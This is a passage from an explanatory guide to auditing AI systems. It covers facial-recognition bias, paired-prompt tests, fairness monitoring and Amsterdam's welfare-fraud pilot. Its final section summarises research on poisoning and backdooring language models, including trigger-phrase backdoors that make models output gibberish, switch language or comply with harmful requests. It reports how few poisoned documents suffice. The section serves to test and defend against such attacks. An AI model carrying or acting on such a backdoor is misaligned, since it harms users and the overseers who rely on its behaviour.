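The official reply relied on human checks, and the police inspectorate found weaknesses in them. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of the November inspection report, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without enough other evidence. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Even careful reviewers may miss false matches because, according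 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on faces that people also find hard to tell apart.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026. Police made 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Outsiders cannot calculate precision for any group without knowing how many of those matches were correct.

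The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software had 100% recall and a 0% false positive rate for every group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This is an exception to the impossibility result, because a model that makes no mistakes has no gaps between groups. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the software as proven to be "without bias" and says forces can start using it in 2027.

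The evidence is not strong enough to call the new software "proven". If a test includes 60 Black women and none of them produces a false match, the true share of Black women who would produce one could still be as high as about 5%. The software has also not yet been shown to achieve the same results on poor-quality images and the full database. The Home Office plans to make independent bias testing compulsory for police technology, and the most useful addition would be regular figures on the outcomes of real searches.

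### Paired-prompt tests for language models

A paired-prompt test works for a language model that answers questions or comments on CVs, even if the model has no flags or false positives to count. The tester writes two prompts that are identical except for a detail that indicates a group, usually a name or pronoun, and compares the outputs. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending matched applications under different names. Since the qualifications are the same in both versions, the tester doesn't need to know who deserves the job.

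Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 CVs twice, once under a name typical of Group A and once under a name typical of Group B. The model recommends an interview for both versions of 450 CVs and for neither version of 480. For 45 CVs it recommends only the Group A version, and for 25 it recommends only the Group B version. The interview rates are 49.5% for Group A and 47.5% for Group B.

Only the 70 CVs with different outcomes carry information about the gap. If the name made no difference, they should split about evenly. A split of 45 to 25 has a p-value of about 0.02. An analyst who treated the results as two separate groups of 1,000 would get a p-value of about 0.37 and probably miss the difference. Because many models give different answers to the same prompt, the tester should also run some identical prompts twice to see how often the outcome changes by chance.

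*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applies this method to hiring decisions by commercial models (including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and open ones. In simple test prompts, an instruction to avoid discrimination removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

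Newer models have replaced those Karvonen and Marks tested, so the study's figures are a poor guide to current products. The direction of the bias also varies with the system and the task. In a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, models that ranked CVs by their similarity to a job description usually favoured names associated with white people. The more lasting lesson from Karvonen and Marks is to test the exact prompt the deployed system uses. For example, a benefit agency would take real questions to its assistant, change only the names, and check whether both answers included the deadline.

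In these tests, a name can suggest class, age or religion as well as ethnicity, so testers should use many names for each group. Simulated hiring decisions also leave out the recruiter, who may ignore the model's advice.

A model can also pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group. If it marks down every CV with a career break, changing the name from Peter to Maria makes no difference, but more women than men will lose interviews because more of them have taken breaks. An employer can detect this by comparing interview rates for men and women among its real applicants, and then has to decide whether career breaks are a legitimate reason to reject someone.

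## Checking for bias when demographic data is missing

An employer usually knows which applicants are men and which are women, but many organisations have no record of people's ethnicity, religion or disability. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gives three reasons: the organisation never collected the data, people declined to provide it, or the records are inconsistent. Sometimes data is missing more often for one group than for another. Without this data, the benefit agency can count its 600 wrong flags a month but cannot tell how many were in Group B.

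### Ways to get group labels

Asking people directly gives the most accurate labels, if enough of them answer. Suppose the agency sends a questionnaire after its investigations. Among Group B applicants without an error, 70% of those not investigated reply, but only 40% of those wrongly investigated do. If Group A's replies do not depend on being investigated, Group B's measured false positive rate drops from 10% to 6%, about the same as Group A's, hiding the gap. It is safer to ask on the application form, before the model has scored anyone, and to store the answers where neither the model nor the caseworkers can see them.

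Linking to official records, such as a population register, avoids the problem of people who do not reply. The agency can send its flags and outcomes to the office that holds the register, which matches the people and returns only the confusion matrix for each group, so the agency does not need to see the labels. In a similar arrangement with Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own records and sent back totals for eight demographic splits, so no individual's data left the city. The journalists had to trust those totals, although they saw no sign of tampering. Many registers record nationality and country of birth but not ethnicity or religion.

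An agency can infer applicants' demographic groups from their names and addresses without their cooperation. A common US method combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to Group B, and members of Group B are four times as likely as members of Group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to Group B are then (0.3 / 0.7) × 4 = 1.71, a probability of 63%. If the agency labels this applicant "B", it has a 37% chance of being wrong.

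The agency could also recruit volunteers, ask them to disclose their group, and run the model on their applications. It would need about 1,500 volunteers, half from each group, to detect the 4.1-point gap in false positive rates. This is a good method to use before release, but volunteers may differ from other applicants, and people may not feel free to refuse a request from the agency that decides their benefits.

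The benefit agency's best starting point is a voluntary question about demographics on the form. Inference is more useful for filling gaps in the answers than for replacing them, because the agency can check the inferences against the answers it has and measure how often they are wrong.

### What EU law allows

EU data protection law gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so an agency can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

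The use must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- It gives access only to authorised people and documents that access.
- It does not let any other party receive or see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
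- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The strict test is in line with what the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported.

The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems, including a benefit agency that builds its own model, will still have to look for it once Article 10 of the AI Act applies. An agency that buys a model may use sensitive data to check the model for bias, but the amendment does not require the agency to do so.

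Some of the conditions affect the choice of method. The ban on access by other parties makes it difficult to give ethnicity data to an outside auditor. The deletion rule makes repeated checks harder, although the agency could keep monthly totals for each group and delete the individual records. The conditions probably also apply to ethnicity inferred from names, because the EU's highest court has treated data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait as sensitive.

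### How wrong labels distort a gap

Suppose the agency infers everyone's group, and the method mislabels 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B. The effect depends on who the mislabelled people are:

| Applicants without an error | Labelled A: wrongly flagged | Labelled B: wrongly flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 428 / 7,280 = 5.9% | 172 / 1,720 = 10.0% | 4.1 points |
| Random labelling errors | 420 / 6,896 = 6.1% | 180 / 2,104 = 8.6% | 2.5 points |
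| Labelling errors linked to address | 292 / 6,896 = 4.2% | 308 / 2,104 = 14.6% | 10.4 points |

Random errors mix the groups together, so the gap shrinks. The people labelled "B" now include 728 members of Group A, about a third of the total. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "A" labels that are right + share of "B" labels that are right − 1)

Here the measured gap is the true gap of 4.1 points × (0.950 + 0.654 − 1), or 2.5 points. To detect this smaller gap, the agency would need about 1,700 truly negative cases with each label, compared with 670 if the labels were correct. If it knows how often each label is right, for example from applicants who stated their group, it can divide the measured gap by the figure in brackets to recover the true gap.

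That correction fails if the labelling errors are related to the model's mistakes. In the last row of the table, the labelling method relies on addresses, and the screening model tends to wrongly flag people in crowded housing. The method labels members of Group A who live in mostly Group B neighbourhoods as "B", and the model wrongly flags 20% of them. It labels members of Group B who live elsewhere as "A", and the model wrongly flags 3% of them. The measured gap is two and a half times the true one, although the method mislabels the same number of people as before. Dividing by 0.604 would widen the measured gap to 17 points.

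The agency can check for this among applicants who stated their group. If the model wrongly flags mislabelled members of Group A much more often than correctly labelled ones, the labelling errors are not random, and the agency should not publish a gap based on inferred labels.

### What to disclose when labels are incomplete

Even a small share of missing labels can make the gap between groups' rates of wrongful flags very uncertain. Suppose 10% of applicants without an error have no recorded group, and 60 of these 900 were wrongly flagged. If all 60 belong to Group B and the other 840 to Group A, the gap is about 8 points. If the 60 belong to Group A and the 840 to Group B, the gap disappears. Neither extreme is likely, but readers cannot judge the published gap without knowing how many labels are missing. New York City's rules on hiring software already require audits to report the number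 of people whose category is unknown.

To test how missing labels affect an audit's recommendations, Tomar used US census survey data to simulate audits that recommended one of five methods of training or adjusting a model. When Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, it changed in 53.8%. The rerun also drew different data, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but an auditor who reported only the 37.3% would probably blame missing labels for ordinary instability. Tomar always used complete labels to measure the gaps between groups, so the experiment doesn't show that those measurements stay accurate when labels are missing.

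Tomar proposes that an audit disclose nine things:

| Topic | What the audit should state |
|---|---|
| What it compared | The methods considered, the rule for choosing between them, and any methods that gave identical predictions |
| How far to trust the result | How much it changes on a rerun with all labels, how many labels were available, and whether some groups lost more of them |
| Who bears the cost | Gaps for combinations of groups, accuracy for the worst-served group, and which group that is |

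The items on lost accuracy guard against a fix that makes the model worse for everyone. One method set separate cut-offs for each group to equalise their error rates. It narrowed the gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but overall accuracy fell by 13.3 points, and accuracy also fell for the worst-served combination. If auditors had published only the narrower gap, the method would have looked like an improvement.

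### Repeating the check on a live system

With labels available, an auditor can examine one case at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) sets a tolerance of five percentage points for the gap. After each case, its procedure compares the best explanation of the data with a gap above the tolerance to the best one with a gap within it. The auditor declares a violation if the first makes the data at least 16 times as likely as the second does, and passes the model if the second makes the data at least 4.75 times as likely as the first does. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, or before the cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

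They tested this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comparing men with women in two US datasets. Each row shows 20 runs on the more thoroughly trained model:

| Dataset and metric | True gap | Average cases examined | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| American Community Survey, demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
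| Adult, equal recall | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| American Community Survey, equal recall | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

The procedure saves a lot of work when the gap is far above the tolerance, but it is often inconclusive when the gap is close to the tolerance. Examining a fixed sample of up to 4,000 cases gave the right answer in at least 95% of runs. For equal recall on the Adult data, however, that sample was certain to give the right answer, because it contained every available case and the researchers had used those same cases to determine the right answer.

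The stopping levels come from a classical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, but the researchers do not claim that their version guarantees that rate. Their version wrongly reported a violation in two of 20 runs on one less thoroughly trained model. They also assume that the auditor knows everyone's group and that the model does not change. The benefit agency's gap of 4.1 points is so close to a five-point tolerance that this audit would probably be inconclusive.

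#### Monitors that run continuously

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of the gap after every decision, with two kinds of 95% interval. A pointwise interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one moment, so it suits a single check. A uniform, or anytime-valid, interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap at all moments together, however long monitoring continues.

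The stronger guarantee requires much more data. To compare two rates, the monitor pairs one case from each group, and after t pairs the pointwise margin of error is about √(7.4/t). The benefit agency gets 1,720 truly negative Group B cases a month, so its pointwise margin after a month would be 6.5 points. That margin would shrink to 4.1 points, the size of the true gap, after two and a half months. The uniform margin would take about 13 months to shrink that far. Both margins are much wider than the ordinary margin of 1.5 points for a month's data, because the formulas allow for the most variable outcomes possible, whereas wrong flags are rare.

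Henzinger and colleagues tested only the pointwise monitors, using simulated bank loans and college admissions. The average intervals were centred on the true values, and each update took 13 to 54 microseconds. A more general monitor, for systems whose internal state is partly hidden, was far less practical. In the lending simulation it needed about four billion observations to narrow its margin from 1 to 0.1.

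The monitors are also limited by their assumption that the system's behaviour does not change, which is what "static" in the title refers to. If the behaviour does change, the running estimate responds slowly, as Waymo's cumulative crash rate does.

#### CUSUM charts for group gaps

A CUSUM is better at detecting change. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a set of auditing tools for medical risk models, apply one to the larger of two gaps, in recall or in false positive rates. They generated artificial patients for 16 diseases in three simulated cohorts, making 48 runs of 40 batches, with 1,200 patients in each batch. Halfway through each run, they made the model miss more sick patients who had public insurance or none. They tried three alarm thresholds:

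| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 | 21 |
| High | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 | 52 |

At the medium threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A threshold that works for one hospital's patients may therefore fail for another's. There were only three cohorts, all simulated, so these results can't show how often this happens. The benefit agency should set its threshold using its own data from a stable period, and do so again if its applicants change.

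Roy and colleagues also show that a finding of no bias can be misleading. The measured gap between age groups was 11 points, but it was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had so few sick patients that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Another KAISEN tool is meant to determine whether a gap comes from the model or from faulty outcome records, using input columns that stand in for group membership. When the researchers gave it the wrong columns in 48 cases where the model was at fault, it reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the gap to the records in the other 12.

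### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam kept demographic data out of its Smart Check model but had enough of it on file to test the model for bias. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city's public entry for the model, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, also lists information about income and housing. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

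The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

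The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. The difference in false positive rates was larger, at 70%. The last row shows the opposite pattern, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. All four rows depend on experts' judgements of what was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

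The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

#### Reweighting

The city corrected the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases.

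A common version of this method weights each case by the number of such cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the benefit example, 10% of all applications contain an error, so the expected number of errors in Group B is 200, but the actual number is 280. Each Group B error therefore gets a weight of 200 / 280 = 0.71, and each Group A error gets 800 / 720 = 1.11. After weighting, errors are equally common in both groups, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that merely indicate a person's group.

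In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling the trade-off between fairness metrics mathematically guaranteed.

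#### The live pilot

Based on these tests, the city stated in the register that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then used the model on live applications in mid-2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). In live use, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found more wrongful flags for applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

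A pilot of nearly 1,600 applications is small for a comparison like this. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a share similar to those in the earlier test. If it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women, the 95% interval for that difference would run from 2% less likely to 52% more likely. The city would have needed about 4,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The pilot therefore could not show that the model was fair, and on these assumptions it was also weak evidence that the model was biased against women. Comparisons of smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, would have been even weaker.

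The figures also warrant caution because the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data when it reran its analysis for the journalists. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall findings were the same.

#### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted to test for about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in roughly 6,400 applications, enough to settle the comparison between women and men, but applicants would have been wrongly investigated in the meantime. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, decided against more testing and later said that continuing with a biased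 algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser for the city, said it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased.

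Critics had opposed the project from the start. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, argued in March 2022 that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One of its members, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the existing process also discriminated but did not see that as a reason to automate it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against narrower groups, such as migrant women, and the sample sizes support his warning.

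Berkers's objection is a good reason to compare the model with caseworkers rather than with perfect fairness. The pilot could not make this comparison because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening. The city could have randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, but that would have left even fewer cases for comparing groups.

De Zwart's main objection is that a city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and no comparison would answer that. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model would need bias checks too, with equal recall as the main metric, because the people it missed would go without money they were owed.

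## Testing how much poisoned data changes a model

Data poisoning is deliberate, whereas the errors and group gaps described so far can all arise by accident. The attacker may want to make a model worse in general or to make it fail only in chosen cases.

Suppose the benefit agency retrains its screening model once a year on the results of its investigations, about 16,800 records. Applicants could tamper with the training data through what they put in their forms, and investigators could do so through their decisions on whether to record an error. Testers therefore have to specify which kind of tampering a test covers.

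### What a robustness claim must state

A claim that a model is "robust to poisoning" is testable only if it specifies who could alter the data, at which stage, how much of it, and for what purpose.

A taxonomy from NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. For models that classify or predict, it describes four types of poisoning:

| Attack | Effect | Example in benefit screening |
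|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | The model gets worse on all kinds of cases | Recall falls from 80% to 50% |
| Targeted poisoning | The model gets a few chosen cases wrong | The model fails to flag one particular applicant |
| Backdoor poisoning | The model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger | The model fails to flag any form with a certain phrase in it |
| Model poisoning | The attacker changes the model directly | A supplier delivers a model with a hidden fault |

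NIST treats control over the records and control over their labels as separate capabilities. An applicant can choose the words on a form but not the investigator's finding, which serves as the label. A corrupt investigator can change that finding. Attacks made without control over the labels, called clean-label attacks, typically need more poisoned records. To use a backdoor, the attacker must also put the trigger into a live input, which is easy for anyone who can apply for a benefit.

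How much data an attacker can poison also depends on their role. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research assumes an outsider who poisons 5% of the data or less to avoid being noticed. A dishonest model builder could poison all of it, so a test at 5% doesn't show how much such a builder could change the model.

For language models, different people supply the data at each stage. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses text from the public web, which attackers can edit. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that someone could poison 0.01% of a public dataset of 400 million images for about $60. Fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors. Feedback comes from people who rate a model's answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues,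 2025) describes one study in which at least 5% of the feedback had to be corrupted and another in which 1% was enough. Many chatbots also look up documents before they answer, and false documents can mislead them without any change to the model. The 2026 survey cites an attack of this type that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five false documents per question.

NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world but lists several cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after users began teaching it to misbehave. Spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify the ransomware. All three systems learned continuously from data that outsiders sent in. The benefit agency's model also learns from outsiders' data, but the agency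 retrains it only once a year, so staff have time to check the new records first.

A testable claim for the screening model might cover an applicant who can place 50 chosen forms among the 16,800 training records but cannot alter investigators' findings. The claim would be that this applicant cannot make the model miss more than 30% of the applications that contain both a material error and the applicant's chosen phrase.

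### The metrics

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

If testers add the trigger phrase to 200 applications that contain a material error, and the poisoned model fails to flag 170 of them, the attack success rate is 85%. But a clean model with 80% recall would miss about 40 of the 200 anyway, so the testers should report its rate on the same inputs (20%) next to the poisoned model's. For outputs that are hard to sort into success and failure, such as answers that vary in how insulting they are, Fendley and colleagues let testers score each attempt between 0 and 1.

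Loss of ordinary accuracy is the difference in accuracy between the clean and poisoned models on inputs without a trigger. Availability poisoning increases this loss, and NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal it. A well-made backdoor barely changes ordinary accuracy, so the agency's control charts would not detect it. Some testers also try phrases that resemble the trigger to find out how precisely the model has learned it.

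The amount of poison needed is the smallest number of altered records that produces a given attack success rate. Testers should report it both as a count and as a share of the training data, such as 50 of 16,800 records, or 0.3%.

Persistence is the attack success rate after a later change to the model, usually further training on clean data. If the rate falls from 85% to 10%, the extra training has removed most of the backdoor.

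Certified robustness is a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training records. The proof covers every possible attack within that limit, whereas the other metrics cover only the attacks that someone tried.

Researchers study some of these metrics more than others. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and counted 35 that contribute to knowledge of whether attacks survive defences, 28 on how success varies with the amount of poison, 23 on persistence after fine-tuning and 15 on clean-label attacks. More papers may report a given metric in passing, since the review counted only research contributions. Some researchers call an attack "stealthy" if its poisoned records are hard to spot, and others if it needs only a small share of the data. Someone who reads that a stealthy attack succeeded 90% of the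 time still needs to find out how many records it used and whether it survived further training.

### Running the test

The agency trains a clean copy of its model and several poisoned copies, using the same settings for all of them. It repeats each training run with different random seeds, which set the model's starting numbers and the order of the records. It does this for several amounts of poison and plots the attack success rate against the number of poisoned records. With five amounts and five seeds, that makes 25 models, which is affordable for a small screening model. These results are invented:

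| Poisoned records (of 16,800) | Share | Median attack success | Range over five seeds | Ordinary recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 18–22% | 80% |
| 25 | 0.15% | 21% | 18–24% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.30% | 24% | 19–58% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 71% | 35–88% | 80% |
| 250 | 1.5% | 94% | 90–97% | 79% |

The agency claimed that the rate would be no more than 30% with 50 poisoned records. The median was 24%, but one of the five models reached 58%, so the claim is false. The agency will deploy only one model, and that model could exceed 30%. Even if all five had stayed below 30%, the chance of a run exceeding it could still be as high as 45% (the upper 95% confidence limit for zero failures in five runs). It would take 29 runs without a failure to bring that limit below 10%.

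Testers need to measure an attack's success at several poisoning levels because it can rise suddenly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a small quantum classifier that detects attacks on computer networks. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the attack records as harmless had no measurable effect, but at 15% (170 records), the classifier let through 38.7% of attacks. Testers also need to train each model with several random seeds. Without any poison, the classifier's accuracy averaged 85.5% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so a single clean model and a single poisoned one could easily differ by that much by chance.

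The curve applies only to the attacks the testers tried. If their attack needs 100 poisoned records, a more skilled attacker might need 40. NIST describes research on a related problem, in which attackers alter inputs to mislead a finished model. The researchers designed new attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them.

### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be safer because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time.

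The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

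The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents.

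The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect it from the poisoning.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoored model they checked did about as well as the original on standard tests of ability.

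Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. At all three dataset sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. That is 5% to 9% of a 1,000-example dataset and less than 0.1% of a 100,000-example one.

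#### Why a percentage misleads

Suppose a developer says its model is safe unless an attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, that threshold is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The attack needed 250, about 600 times fewer. Doubling the clean data would halve the attacker's share and make the model look safer, although the same 250 documents might still be enough.

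The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only while the other training settings stay the same. When Souly and colleagues changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90. An agency therefore cannot take 250 as a universal safety limit. Its screening model is also a different type, trained on forms instead of web text, so the agency needs to measure a separate curve for it.

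#### What the study does not show about harmful behaviour

Producing gibberish is a disruptive but simple behaviour for a model to learn. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A model may comply with harmful requests before it has had safety training, so researchers can't tell whether a backdoor for harmful compliance works until that training is over. The study tested harmful compliance only in fine-tuning. More complex behaviour, such as taking harmful actions in particular situations, might need more poisoned documents.

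The backdoors might also not have survived in a finished product. In one test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, chosen to counter the behaviour the attack had taught. A developer who didn't know what the attacker wanted would find it harder to write such examples.

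Later work shows that a backdoor can survive further training on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters survived clean training to follow instructions and use software tools. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of models that reason step by step, found that further training on clean data lowered attack success only from 81% to 80%. All these models are small by current standards, so it remains uncertain whether backdoors would persist in the largest models.

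### Where the number matters and where the share does

The strongest support from 2026 comes from *SilentCall* (2026), which tested a different hidden behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and installation became common from about 1,000. Even when they made up 49% of the training data, 750 poisoned examples did not reliably install it, and the researchers found no steady relationship between the share of poisoned data and installation. The number needed was far higher than 250, which confirms that it depends on the behaviour and the model.

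*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample. When an attack aimed to change a model's attitude towards a chosen subject, its success varied with the percentage of poisoned data, not the absolute count.

The share also matters if the attacker only wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained clean and poisoned language models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was approximately:

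increase in perplexity = C × (poisoned share)^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results. Standard theory for a smoothly behaving model gives a = 2, so doubling the poisoned share would quadruple the damage. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and both constants changed with model size and training time. A formula fitted to a small model therefore may not apply to a large one.

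The difference makes sense because clean data hardly ever contains a given rare phrase, so it barely competes with poisoned records that teach the model a response to that phrase. An attacker who wants to make the model worse at ordinary text has to outweigh all the clean examples of it. But the results of Draganov and colleagues show that this explanation does not cover every hidden change. A tester should vary both the number of poisoned records and the amount of clean data.

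### When clean data strengthens a poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves. When they added clean examples of the same kind, the models learned a backdoor.

In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German when a prompt contained a trigger. A model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples never did this. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and none without it. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone had no such effect. In another experiment, the share of misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile) answers under a particular instruction was 4.3% before training, 6.7% after training without clean data, and 15.7% when the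 researchers mixed in clean data.

An invented example from benefit screening shows why this can happen. Suppose every tampered record comes from a self-employed applicant, contains a certain phrase and is labelled "no error". A model trained only on these records could link "no error" to either the phrase or self-employment. If the agency adds genuine records of self-employed applicants, some with errors and none with the phrase, the model can link "no error" to the phrase instead of self-employment. Clarke and colleagues propose this kind of explanation and show that a simple regression model reproduces the general pattern.

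The effect requires a feature that appears in the poisoned examples but not in the clean ones. It is strongest when the two sets are otherwise similar, and unrelated clean data usually has little or no effect. The effect also requires enough poisoned examples, about 500 for one of the models. The researchers made the poisoned data themselves and tested only two small language models and an image classifier, so it is not yet known whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in large models.

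The agency should test the full mixture of data it plans to use. If it buys 5,000 records from a supplier, trains a model on them alone and finds nothing wrong, it has not shown that they are safe to add to its own data.

### Certifying a prediction by vote

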